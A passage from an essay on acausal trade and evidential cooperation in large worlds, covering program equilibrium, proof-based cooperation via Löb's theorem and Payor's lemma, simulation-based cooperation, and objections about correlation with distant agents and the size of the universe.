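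Such dependence is possible if the belief comes from an accurate model of how she decides. Suppose Ada is a computer program, and Ben has its complete text and knows its inputs. He can then work out what the program will do. If it will switch to the selfish choice at the last step, the text already contains whatever produces the switch, so a correct calculation of Ada's choice won't come out as "compromise". This doesn't resolve the circularity that arises when each side predicts the other.

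### Running or matching the other program

The obvious method, in which each program runs the other and copies what it does, never returns an answer. Ada's program begins by running Ben's, which begins by running Ada's, and so on without end.

In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each found a way round this problem. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players submit programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's text before it moves. Their program cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ada and Ben both submit it, they get 14 each. If Ada submits anything else, Ben's program will defect and she will get at most 10, so she can't gain by cheating. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the idea in 2004 and called it "program equilibrium", meaning a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one.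 He proved that such equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit him to. For Ada and Ben that minimum is 10. So 14 each and 10 each are both equilibrium outcomes, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the better one.

Cooperation that depends on matching texts is fragile. Filan (2026) interviewed Oesterheld about program equilibrium in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space in one program would make both defect. Both would also defect if one program were written as "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but Ada and Ben cannot. Looser tests of the text are open to the cheating they are meant to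 prevent. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which several programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. He thought the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though they seem bound to get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other.

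Write □*X* for "there is a proof of *X*", where proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. One might expect these axioms to prove "if there is a proof of *X*, then *X*" for every statement *X*. Löb showed that they do so only when they also prove *X* itself. So anyone who can establish □*X* → *X* within arithmetic gets *X* for free. Now let *A* be the statement that Ada's FairBot compromises and *B* the statement that Ben's does. Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

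1. □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*, because that is how the two programs work.
2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*), from line 1.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both statements together gives a proof of each.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from lines 3 and 2.
5. *A* and *B*, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both compromise. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The derivation doesn't rely on the two programs being alike, so it still works if Ada and Ben wrote theirs in different languages. It even works for some pairs of programs that search for proofs from different axioms.

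Suppose Ada tries to cheat by submitting a program that looks for the proof but is selfish even if it finds it. Then *A* is false. Nearly everyone believes that arithmetic does not prove false statements, and if that is right, Ben's FairBot finds no proof of *A* and is selfish too. The last-minute defection fails because the first half of line 1 no longer holds, and the rest of the argument depended on it.

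The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. FairBot is selfish by default and needs a proof before it will compromise. If both programs instead compromised by default, and were selfish only on proving that the other was selfish, the same five lines would prove that both are selfish. So the theorem shows that agents who adopt one particular rule will cooperate with each other, and can do so without being exploited, but not that clever agents in general will cooperate.

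Barasz and colleagues are not satisfied with FairBot, because it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Their preferred program, PrudentBot, also checks that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. This may sound like the cheating that the construction was meant to rule out, but they defend it with the example of a woman with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could have mutated into something that would put her in hospital, and it hasn't, but nobody thinks she should repay it by spreading it, because it would have behaved the same way whatever she did. On this view, keeping the apple is fine if the donation will come anyway.

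FairBot as described may have to search through proofs of any length, which no real agent could do. A practical version would stop at some maximum length, and it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem still applies with that limit. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for agents with bounded resources, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published his work in 2019. Bounded agents can therefore also reach cooperation by proof if the limit is high enough, though Barasz and colleagues concede that the computations might still be intractably long.

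### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem itself is rather roundabout, since it requires an extra sentence that refers to its own provability. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presented a shorter route based on a lemma by James Payor. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in some group compromises. Each member follows a rule: compromise if you can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. If all of them follow it, then □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Payor's lemma is that *x* must then be provable, and the proof takes six steps:

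1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true of any statement.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because whatever follows from a provable statement by a provable step is itself provable.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which is the assumption about the group.
4. □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because step 4 is now a proof of what stands inside the brackets.
6. *x*, from steps 5 and 3.

Critch counts about eighteen lines in a proof that uses Löb's theorem. A commenter on his post explained the idea as looking at what the opponent is thinking while assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether you cooperate, the answer is yes, which ends the loop. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes this as closer to how people think about such problems: "I imagine you imagining me, and we're done." The post's method of proof has to go four levels deep for the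 Löb route but only two for Payor's.

A different commenter pointed out that a conditional with a false first half counts as true in this logic, so a member who proved that there was no proof of *x* would satisfy the rule and compromise anyway, which seems self-destructive. The reply was that this can't happen, because a consistent system of this kind never proves that a statement has no proof.

For two agents, the lemma adds less than it first appears to. The corresponding program compromises when it can prove that the other program would compromise if the other's compromising were provable. Another comment on Critch's post shows that this happens exactly when the program can prove that the other compromises, so it behaves like FairBot. A July 2026 follow-up to the post on Kripke frames acknowledges this in its title. Payor's simpler explanation of why these agents cooperate is still useful,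 especially if it holds up where Löb's theorem does not.

### Simulations that end

Another drawback of proof is that some agents are too opaque for anyone to prove much about them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of a large neural network. They return to simulation and build on a program that Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, that program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright, which ends the chain. The earlier programs all copy that cooperation, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, there are 19 nested simulations on average.

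Ada gains nothing by cheating against this program. If her program is always selfish, Ben's program compromises only with probability ε, so she gets 10 + 6ε (10.3 when ε is 5%) instead of 14. Her program also can't compromise in simulation and cheat in the real run, because both runs receive the same kind of input and nothing distinguishes them.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and each of those has two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers, which they use to agree on how deep the simulation goes. Their programs can then sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's can. They also show that without shared random numbers, no programs that work by simulation can sustain all of these outcomes. This could limit trade among many isolated agents, who have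 no random numbers in common, but Cooper and colleagues find that the gap closes when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Ada's payoffs have this form, because she adds up what she gets from each region.

### When nobody can read the code

All of these results assume that each program can read the other's text, but isolated agents have no such text to read. Barasz and colleagues call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" notably artificial. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems imply that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They add that people's ability to read one another resembles the setup only very slightly. Oesterheld made the same point to Filan, saying that he may have a vague model of how another person's brain works but has no source code he could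 run.

These games are less acausal than they look, because the players exchange code. A player who submits FairBot affects what the other program does, since that program reads FairBot's code. Someone who accepts causal decision theory can therefore consistently submit FairBot. Ada, however, never submits anything to Ben. She can hope that he has worked out what her program must be, but she can't influence whether he has. The theorems show that two agents can each make their help conditional on the other's without circularity, which answers the suspicion that reciprocity is incoherent, but they don't explain how Ada and Ben could come to know enough about each other.

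Ada can still gain by compromising if Ben has only a probable description of her. Suppose he compromises exactly when he predicts that she will. She then gains by compromising as long as his prediction is right more than two-thirds of the time, whether she compromises or not. The threshold is the same for a partner who merely resembles her. The theorems describe the limiting case in which Ben is always right.

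But a good record of prediction is not enough. Imagine a hundred agents who all fit Ben's description of Ada, ninety of whom will compromise. He predicts that each of them will compromise, and he is right 90% of the time. The ten cheats get 16 each and the others 14, because his prediction is the same for everyone. In the terms used earlier, *p* equals *q*. Ben has to be right about the cheats as well, which means that his description must include whatever it is that makes some agents of Ada's kind cheat and others not. This is where the apple objection is strongest. It is easy to imagine a distant mind that knows roughly what sort of creature we are, and much harder to imagine one that knows which of us would eat the apple. (If the hundred agents reason alike, then Ada's decision to cheat is itself evidence that more of them will cheat, but that is an appeal to correlation and no longer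 to prediction.)

Errors also multiply when agents model each other modelling each other. Suppose that Ada and Ben use a version of Oesterheld's program that needs no exchange of code. With probability ε it compromises outright. Otherwise it picks a program from its guesses about the other agent, runs it and copies the result. Let *m* be the probability that it picks the right one, and suppose pessimistically that every wrong guess is a selfish program. If each agent compromises with probability *x*, then *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*mx*. With ε at 5% and *m* at 90%, *x* is only about 34%, because the chain of simulations is long and one wrong guess anywhere in it prevents cooperation. With ε at 50% the chains are much shorter, and *x* rises to about 91%. Ada still has no reason to cheat, since compromising raises the probability that Ben compromises by 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percentage points, and she needs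 an increase of only about 33 points. So agents whose guesses are fairly good can still cooperate if ε is high enough to allow for mistakes. But if *m* is below a third, Ada does better by cheating whatever ε is. This leaves open where *m* would come from, given how many different agents there might be.

Proof-based cooperation works less well under uncertainty. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) explains why Löb's theorem has no straightforward counterpart for probabilities. A person can be nearly certain of something without anything like a proof, and she can think that her opinion about *x* is very probably accurate while also thinking that *x* is very probably false. If a straightforward counterpart held, she would have to believe *x* as soon as she trusted her opinion about it. Demski adds that cooperation based on the theorem can depend on exactly which axioms each agent reasons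 from, even when both agents are confident that both sets are sound.

Payor's lemma may do better, since its proof uses only two simple rules about provability. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) claims a version for probabilities, though its author now vouches only for "some of the core intuitions". Demski thought the lemma promising but could not yet say what decision procedure would follow from it. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes cooperation under uncertainty as something the lemma would provide "if it works out". Nobody has yet extended the most rigorous defence of reciprocity to the situation Ada and Ben are in.

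### Whether this is trade

Some LessWrong users object to the word "trade". One argued that the core of trade is a quid pro quo, in which one party's act causes the other to do something in return it would not otherwise have done. Years earlier, another had complained that calling the agents' reasoning "acausal" is terribly misleading if they have some way of verifying compliance. If both are right, the term "acausal trade" contradicts itself.

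The contributor who told the apple story anticipated this objection and replied that if you will act when I do and not otherwise, that is enough for trade, whatever the relationship is called. FairBot gives this reply some support. Two FairBots have a quid pro quo, since each helps on condition that the other does. They check this by proof before they act, whereas ordinary traders inspect what arrives. Another commenter preferred the term "coordination", meaning that agents in different places carry out their parts of a shared policy. That is probably the better word for cooperation through correlation, where nobody checks anything.

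Still, the critics are right that "trade" can make the idea sound safer than it is. People who trade usually have some remedy if the other side doesn't deliver, and Ada has none. She gains nothing by giving up 2 if Ben's choice doesn't depend on hers. But if it depends on hers strongly enough, and she accepts that this kind of dependence should count, she has a reason to compromise even if this isn't a trade in the usual economic sense.

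## The objection that distant agents do not decide as we do

Someone can accept everything evidentialists say about copies and still decline to trade with Ben. Ada can infer what her copy will do from her own choice because both run the same program on the same inputs. Ben comes from another part of the universe and has a different body and history. He may not think about decisions at all as she does, and if so, her choice is poor evidence about his. This objection applies to correlation, not to reciprocity.

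How much the objection matters depends on how much evidence Ada needs.

### The break-even point for two agents

Compromising is worthwhile for Ada if it raises the probability she gives to Ben's compromising by more than one third. This is the threshold given earlier, her loss of 2 divided by her benefit of 6. The increase in probability is *p* − *q*, which is what "correlation" means from here on.

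In *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, Buhler reaches a similar threshold by another route. Let α be the probability that the two choices are linked, meaning they must match, and let *g* be the probability that Ben compromises if they are not linked. Then *p* is α + (1 − α)*g* and *q* is (1 − α)*g*, so *p* − *q* = α. Ada therefore needs a chance of more than one in three that Ben is linked to her. She doesn't need to know *g*, because being selfish gains her 2 whether or not an unlinked Ben compromises.

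In some games she would need to know *g*, the probability that an unlinked partner cooperates. In Hofstadter's game, defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector, and the threshold is (*g* + 1)/(*g* + 3). It rises with *g*, from one third if an unlinked partner is sure to defect, to one half if he is sure to cooperate.

The correlation threshold of one third is hard to meet with an alien, though easy with a near-copy. If Ada's correlation with Ben is 1%, she gives up 2 for an expected return of 0.06.

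### The break-even point for many agents

ECL assumes that there are a great many agents, which changes the calculation. Suppose a thousand agents share Ben's values, each with a region to run, and each one's compromise is worth 6 to Ada. If her correlation with each is 1%, her compromise raises the expected number of others who compromise by ten, so she gives up 2 and gains an expected 60. She would break even at a correlation of one in three thousand. So the fact that aliens are not copies of us does not by itself defeat ECL, at least if many weak correlations can legitimately be added up. The comparison with Pascal's wager addresses whether they can.

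However, this sum leaves out the value-sharers. A universe with room for a thousand agents like Ben probably also contains agents who reason like Ada and want what she wants. If she compromises, they are more likely to compromise too. Each time one of them does, Ada loses another 2, because she cares about that region and its owner would otherwise have run it entirely for things she values. Let *S* be the sum of her correlations with the value-sharers and *D* the sum of her correlations with everyone else. Compromise pays when

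6*D* > 2(1 + *S*).

As an illustration, suppose there are a thousand value-sharers besides Ada and a thousand others:

| Correlation with each value-sharer | Break-even correlation with each of the others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 |

These figures are hypothetical and rest on the assumption that every other agent's compromise is worth the full 6 to Ada. If the others divided their favours among many sets of values, each compromise might be worth much less to her, and the thresholds would rise.

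Once value-sharers matter at all, Ada benefits from compromise only if her correlation with the others is at least about a third of her correlation with value-sharers. Compromise can therefore benefit her when both correlations are weak, but not when her correlation with the others is much the weaker of the two. At 0.9 with value-sharers and 0.1 with the others, she gains 600 from compromise and loses 1,802. With Ben alone, a correlation of 0.1 would have given her a net loss of only 1.4. Her loss is far larger when there are many agents like her, because in expectation hundreds of them make the same mistake.

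### Buhler's conditions for linked decisions

Oesterheld's examples of players who differ only in their basketball skills or the typeface of their instructions suggest that decisions can stay linked despite a good deal of variation. In *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Buhler (2022) proposes three conditions that the link requires.

The players need compatible decision theories. If someone tells a causalist and an evidentialist that their decisions are linked, the evidentialist will cooperate and the causalist will defect, so their decisions were not linked. The players also need to form beliefs in similar ways, so that similar evidence leads them to similar conclusions, and neither can be free to change how it forms beliefs on its own. Finally, they need to have seen compatible evidence. Two evidentialists can fail to cooperate because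 only one of them believes their decisions are linked.

A commenter thought the second and third conditions unnecessary. Suppose two players use entirely different evidence and methods but reach the same beliefs, including the belief that they share their beliefs and their decision procedure. If that procedure is evidential, both will cooperate, and how they formed their beliefs seems irrelevant. Buhler replied that two players' belief in a link between their decisions does not create one. For example, a player might cooperate because she believes her decision is linked to her partner's, when the partner always cooperates and would have done so anyway.

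The commenter is right that an agent can only act on the beliefs she has. But to decide whether to believe that she and Ben are linked, Ada needs some account of how he would come to agree with her. The commenter conceded that in practice two players would usually need similar methods and evidence to arrive at the right beliefs.

In a later essay, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler, 2023), he argues that people rarely meet these conditions, even with themselves. ("Cause prio" is short for cause prioritisation, the choice of which problems to work on.) A person may react differently to the same fact depending on her mood, or on the status and voice of whoever tells her. Buhler says that on an ambitious day, he would look for evidence that he and his partner are linked, estimate the probability and do the calculation. On other days, he would think a link too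 unlikely to be worth investigating, and defect. So he might not be linked even to a slightly earlier version of himself.

This is a good description of how people think, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. Buhler treats a link as something two agents either have or lack, and his examples show how easily small differences break it. Ada only needs a probability of a link, and that probability can be low if she has many partners. If her moods also break her links with agents who share her values, she loses less by compromising, just as she gains less. Fragility weakens the case for compromise only if the surviving links are mostly with agents who want what Ada wants.

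### Correlation with agents who share one's values

Buhler thinks they are. He asks who is more likely to be linked to a woman who has just had lunch, the same woman before lunch or a stranger elsewhere in the universe who also believes in superrationality. Nearly everyone would pick the woman before lunch. He compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor and are less often the result of convergent evolution. If linked agents usually share an origin, such as their genes, experiences or the way they are built, that origin has probably shaped their values too. Ada's linked partners would then mostly want what she wants, or else have values she can't predict. The second possibility is part of the objection about knowing what partners want.

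Buhler accepts that ECL is right in theory but denies that it should change what people do. When he posted the essay, he warned that it might not reflect his current views and said that an earlier piece by DiGiovanni made the same case better.

DiGiovanni's post of 26 December 2025 sketches a model of decision-making in which an agent's decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. He applies his scepticism to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably extends to advanced superintelligences. This is the most serious of the recent criticisms because it grants that distant agents may be correlated but disputes the relative strength of the correlations, on which Ada's calculation depends. If her correlation with agents who don't share her values is less than about a third of her correlation with those who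 do, she should be selfish even if all these agents are convinced evidentialists.

Buhler suggests that even if very few of Ada's linked partners have different values, the gains might still be large if she has an enormous or infinite number of partners. This doesn't help at the terms in the table, because multiplying both groups by a million multiplies what Ada gains and what she gives up equally, so a losing policy loses more. It would help if favours required less sacrifice, since an agent who can produce a great deal of what others want while giving up almost nothing can still benefit when the gap is much wider.

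### Whether agents can share reasoning without sharing values

Defenders of ECL reply that agents can reason in the same way while having different values. Oesterheld argues that this is true of us and his imaginary Namuhs, who think about a decision as we do but want different things. Similarly, rival companies can employ accountants who follow the same rules for the benefit of different owners. If Ada asks whether giving weight to other agents' values would serve her own, Ben, whose values differ from hers, can ask the same question about his. Her answer is then about as good evidence of Ben's answer as it is of the answer of someone who shares her values.

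Buhler agrees that agents with different values can arrive at the same decision theory, but he argues that this is not enough, because they would also have to form beliefs in similar ways and from compatible evidence.

His lunch example does not show how large the gap is, because the woman before lunch is almost a copy of the woman after it, and very few of the agents who share Ada's values are likely to be that similar to her. Many would have arisen independently on other planets, and they might think as differently from her as Ben does. A common origin does not guarantee common values either. People on Earth share nearly all of their evolutionary history and still disagree about religion, animals and the importance of future generations. If there are other civilisations very like ours, they contain people who reason much as Ada does but disagree with her about these things. She might trade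 with them, though they would probably have less to offer her than an agent with more unusual wants.

Even so, the reply doesn't refute DiGiovanni's conclusion. It assumes that Ada is deciding whether to give weight to other agents' values in general. She might instead be deciding what to do with her region, given the particular things she wants to see there. A value-sharer would face that decision too, but Ben would face a different one. Her actual thinking probably involves some of each, and nobody can reliably say how much. An advocate of ECL therefore has to defend a claim about the size of a ratio, which is much stronger than the claim that rational agents can have different values.

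### Partners in unequal positions

So far, Ada and Ben have faced symmetric choices. Real partners would have different resources and options, so it isn't obvious which of Ben's acts would correspond to Ada's compromise.

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, suggests that the correlated act is following a procedure. An agent considers everyone else who is trying to decide what to do and looks for a joint plan that each of them would expect to be better, by its own standards, than just pursuing its own values. The plan should also be fair and easy for others to think of. The agent then carries out its part. Because the argument for doing this does not refer to anyone's particular circumstances, Finnveden thinks that one agent's decision to follow the procedure may be good evidence that others follow it, even if they then do very different things.

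In his example, one player can pay $1 to give the other $5, and the other can send back any amount. Each player thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the procedure has the second player send back $2.33, the first expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and the second expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, which is about 17 cents each.

Finnveden also gives a general condition for a mutually beneficial deal between two large groups with different values. An agent's leverage is the benefit it gives the other side divided by what it gives up. Each group also has a correlation ratio, which is its members' correlation with the other group divided by their correlation with their own. Such a deal exists when the product of the two ratios and the two leverages is greater than 1, provided that one side can adjust how much it contributes. Ada and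 Ben each have a leverage of 3, so the product of the two ratios must exceed one ninth. If the ratios are equal, each must exceed one third, as in the table.

His example has agents who want paperclips and agents who want staples. The first group can make six staples with the resources it needs for one paperclip, while the second needs the same resources for either. With one agent on each side and a correlation of 0.1, no deal is possible, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 is 0.06. With huge numbers on each side and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6, or 1.5, and they can trade. So an absolute correlation that is too weak for two agents to trade can be enough for two large populations.

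This condition does not depend on the number of agents on each side, because the terms can compensate for a difference in numbers. Suppose that agents like Ben outnumber agents like Ada by 10,000 to 1,000, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.2 between them. If everyone made a full compromise, Ben would lose, since in expectation 5,000 other agents with his values would give up value along with him. But if each agent on his side makes only a tenth of a full compromise, giving up 0.2 to provide 0.6 to the other side, both sides gain about 200.

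The condition also shows how much it helps against DiGiovanni's objection when favours require little of the giver. If each side's correlation with the other were a hundredth of its correlation with its own members, each would need a leverage above 100. That would rule out the bargain between Ada and Ben, but it might still leave room for favours that require almost nothing of the giver.

Finnveden's condition assumes a lot of common knowledge. Agents must agree on how many agents are on each side, but an agent that treats its own existence as evidence will tend to think its own kind is common. Finnveden expects some variation and uncertainty to be tolerable but admits they would make fair deals harder to find.

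He also describes a game in which the procedure goes wrong. Two players can help each other at the expense of a third, so that each of them gains $2 and the third loses $2. If the third joins in, the other two gain $3 each and he loses $3. The total gain is then only $3, so no transfer can leave the first two with at least $2 each and the third without a loss. The third player would prefer that nobody cooperate, and the other two would prefer to leave him out. So evidence that others will follow the procedure does not always give an agent a reason to join them.

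### Whether there is a right answer about correlation

These calculations assume that Ada's estimate of a correlation can be correct or incorrect, but correlations may be partly subjective. If she and Ben are deterministic programs with fixed inputs, what each will do is a mathematical fact, although neither knows it yet. Asking what his program would return if hers returned a different answer from the one it actually returns is a little like asking what else would be true if 507 divided by 13 were 38 instead of 39.

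Ada will still have an opinion, based on rules of thumb about which programs tend to behave alike. Experience has tested those rules only against what programs did, never against what would have followed if a program had answered differently. Two excellent reasoners could therefore agree about everything that happens and still disagree about correlations, with nothing to show either of them wrong.

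Suppose Ada puts the correlation between them at 0.5 and Ben puts it at 0.3. Ben will refuse equal terms, because 0.3 is below one third. Both would accept terms in which Ben makes four fifths of a full compromise and Ada makes a full one, but they could settle on those terms only if each knew the other's estimate. If Ben's estimate were 0.1, no terms would suit them both. Ada could then lose by compromising, even though her estimate was high and nobody could fault it.

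Disagreement of this kind may be limited. Any sensible rule of thumb implies that exact copies will act alike, and agents who are very good at predicting real programs may end up with similar rules because some rules work better. But success at prediction constrains beliefs about what would have happened otherwise much less than it constrains beliefs about facts. Buhler assumes that there is an objective fact about whether two decisions are linked. He calls this assumption controversial but thinks his conclusions would hold without it.

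### Helping agents who cannot help in return

A critic might still say that Ada has no reason to help Ben if her choice is no evidence about his. Oesterheld's point that the agent one helps need not be the agent who helps back applies here, and Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, works out a case in which influence runs in only one direction. ("Influence" here means evidence that one agent's choice provides about another's.)

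Suppose his example has three agents, Ada, Ben and Carol. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Ada's choice raises the probability that Ben makes the corresponding choice by 50 percentage points but is no evidence about Carol's. Ben's choice is related to Carol's in the same way, and Carol's to Ada's. If Ada sends money to Ben, that is evidence that Ben sends money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Ada. If she sends it to Carol, that is evidence that Ben sends money to her, so she pays $1 and expects $1.50. Each agent does best by helping the agent who has influence over it, rather than the one it has influence over.

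Such lopsided influence can arise without anyone making a mistake. Finnveden describes players in a circle, each of whom learns what the neighbour on the right has done before deciding whether to help that neighbour. Her own decision can then give her little further evidence about what that neighbour did, but it can still be evidence about what the neighbour on her left will do, which she has not seen.

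Help can pass around a circle like this, or along an endless line, but not along a finite line in which each agent can help only the next. The first agent receives nothing, so he has no reason to give. The second can then expect nothing from the first, so he has no reason to give either, and so on down the line.

Finnveden concludes more generally that an agent probably has no acausal reason to help those who think they have no influence over it. Committed causalists are presumably among them. Indirect help therefore widens the range of possible partners, but every agent in the circle must still be correlated with another that can help it. If such correlations nearly always hold between agents who already want the same things, helping in a circle does not produce a trade.

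### Knowledge that destroys correlation

Learning more about her partners might settle Ada's doubts, but it can also remove her reason to cooperate, as the postal worker's forecast did in Oesterheld's story. A reader commenting on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* noted that learning a lot about a partner seems good for reciprocity and bad for ECL, and suspected that this was because the two involve learning different kinds of things.

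Finnveden's analysis supports that suspicion. If an agent learns what her partner has chosen, this tends to destroy the correlation between their choices. Learning how similar the partner's reasoning is to hers may raise or lower her estimate of the correlation, but she has no reason to expect it to fall. She should generally be willing to gather evidence about this similarity if doing so takes few resources and might change her decision.

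It is less obvious how she should use that evidence. Finnveden adds buttons to the three-player example. For 10 cents each, they reveal whether Ada's influence over Ben, Ben's over Carol and Carol's over Ada is total or absent, with even odds in each case. Ada does better to find out whether Carol has influence over her, and to pay Carol only if she does. When Ada has influence over Ben, he will then discover this and pay her. Her expected payment falls to 50 cents and her expected receipts stay at $1.50, so after paying for the button she is 90 cents ahead, compared with 50 cents if she had simply paid Carol. If she instead found out whether she had influence over Ben, and paid Carol only if she did, Ben would be likely to pay Ada only if he had influence over Carol. That would halve her expected receipts to 75 cents as well as halving her expected payment, leaving her worse off than if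 she had simply paid Carol, even before she paid for the button.

This works because the players settle on whole policies before they press anything. An agent who decides again after each new piece of evidence may find that the evidence has removed her influence and her reason to cooperate. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is meant to deal with this problem by having her keep to the policy that looked best before the evidence arrived, when she and her partners may have had more in common.

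But an evidentialist who is not already updateless cannot get all of these benefits by becoming updateless. In another of Finnveden's examples, two players each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. Each player can choose an updateless program or one that always defects. Two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike, and the first player thinks there is a 50% chance that the second will choose one. Her updateless program would therefore cooperate, since it would calculate that paying $1 brings her an expected $5. But she believes that her choice of program is no evidence about which program the other player chooses or what his program does. She therefore expects the updateless program to give away $1 for nothing, and chooses the one that always defects.

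Finnveden suspects that this holds generally, at least where the agents cannot predict or observe each other. An evidentialist would want her later self to help the agents she was correlated with when she made the commitment, not the agents her later self happened to resemble. So updatelessness can keep later knowledge from destroying a correlation that Ada already has, but it gives her no reason to acquire one with Ben if they are not correlated when she commits.

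## The objection that we cannot know who is out there or what they want

Even if distant agents decide much as Ada does, she can't help them unless she knows that they exist and what would help them. Some critics doubt that she has any partners. Others accept that she has partners but deny that she could know what they want. The second objection is much harder to answer.

### Whether there are any partners

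Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so the case for trading partners depends on how much universe there is beyond the part we can see. The visible part is about 93 billion light years across. Measurements put the curvature of space very close to zero. On the standard model of cosmology, space is infinite if the curvature is zero or negative, and Oesterheld considers this perhaps the least extraordinary reason to expect a great many agents. If the curvature is slightly positive, space is finite but still large. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk estimated in 2011 a 99% chance that the whole universe is at least 251 times the size of the visible part.

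In an infinite universe that is roughly the same everywhere, creatures who think about acausal trade almost certainly evolved more than once, however unlikely that was in any one place. But a finite universe, even one 251 times the size of the visible part, might contain nobody but us if life rarely starts. Physicists may never be able to rule out a finite universe, because no measurement is precise enough to show that the curvature of space is exactly zero.

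Another reason comes from inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast for a brief period in the very early universe. In a popular version called eternal inflation, the expansion never stops everywhere at once, and new universes keep forming, many of them with different physical constants. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), an online poll that drew 1,675 responses, 51% called inflation the best explanation for the puzzles of the early universe, according to Spider's Web's *Fizycy podzieleni w sprawie fundamentu Wszechświata. Kłócą się jak politycy* (2026). *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) surveyed 85 physicists at a conference and found that inflation was the most popular view, but short of a majority. Neither group was a random sample, and a physicist can accept inflation without accepting that it is eternal.

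The universe might also be large in time. If it repeatedly expands and collapses, each cycle could produce its own civilisations. In the *Big Mysteries Survey*, 68.4% of respondents took "the big bang" to mean only that the universe evolved from a hot, dense state. That definition leaves open whether time had a beginning, so it allows for earlier cycles, but it is not evidence that there were any.

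Physicists dispute the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics more than any of this. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports on a *Nature* survey that found them widely divided. Many worlds got 15% of the answers and information-based approaches got 17%, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything*. The 15% is near the bottom of the range in the older polls that Oesterheld cites. Many worlds requires that the wavefunction, the mathematical description of a quantum state, represents something real, and only 36% thought that it does, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. Some of the others may think only that unobservable branches aren't worth discussing, not that they don't exist.

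Someone who rejects many worlds and eternal inflation can still expect partners because space is so large. Ada also doesn't have to be sure that they exist. In the earlier example, there are a thousand agents who share her values and a thousand who don't, each with a 1% correlation with her. If they all exist, compromise gains her 60 and loses her 22, for a net gain of 38. If she is alone, she loses 2. So compromise is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that they exist is more than one in twenty. Oesterheld argues more generally that we should plan mainly for a large universe, because our decisions matter more if more agents are correlated with us. He adds that this doesn't hold for every set of values. An agent who cares about average welfare across the universe has more influence in a small one, so she might plan for that instead. Whether large numbers should outweigh doubt in this way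 is part of the comparison with Pascal's wager.

Doubt about whether partners exist is therefore a weak objection, at least for agents who care about totals. But the calculation assumes that each partner's compromise is worth 6 to Ada, which requires her partners to have some idea what she wants.

### Too many possible minds

A critic of the story about the apple and the charity objected that Ada has no description of Ben, only a general picture of the universe and the minds it might contain. There are far more possible minds than atoms in the visible universe. Suppose civilisations wanting an apple in a particular spot make up one in 10<sup>100</sup> of the total. If Ada divided her attention in proportion, they would get less than one atom's worth of computing for a nanosecond. For all she knows, just as many civilisations want that spot kept free of apples.

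This nearly rules out reciprocity between strangers. Mutual simulation worked only if the chance *m* of guessing the other agent's program was above a third, and with that many candidates *m* would be practically zero. Correlation requires only a rough idea of what distant agents tend to want, so the number of possible minds matters less. But Ada still has to worry that some of them want the opposite of what others want.

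### When favours cancel out

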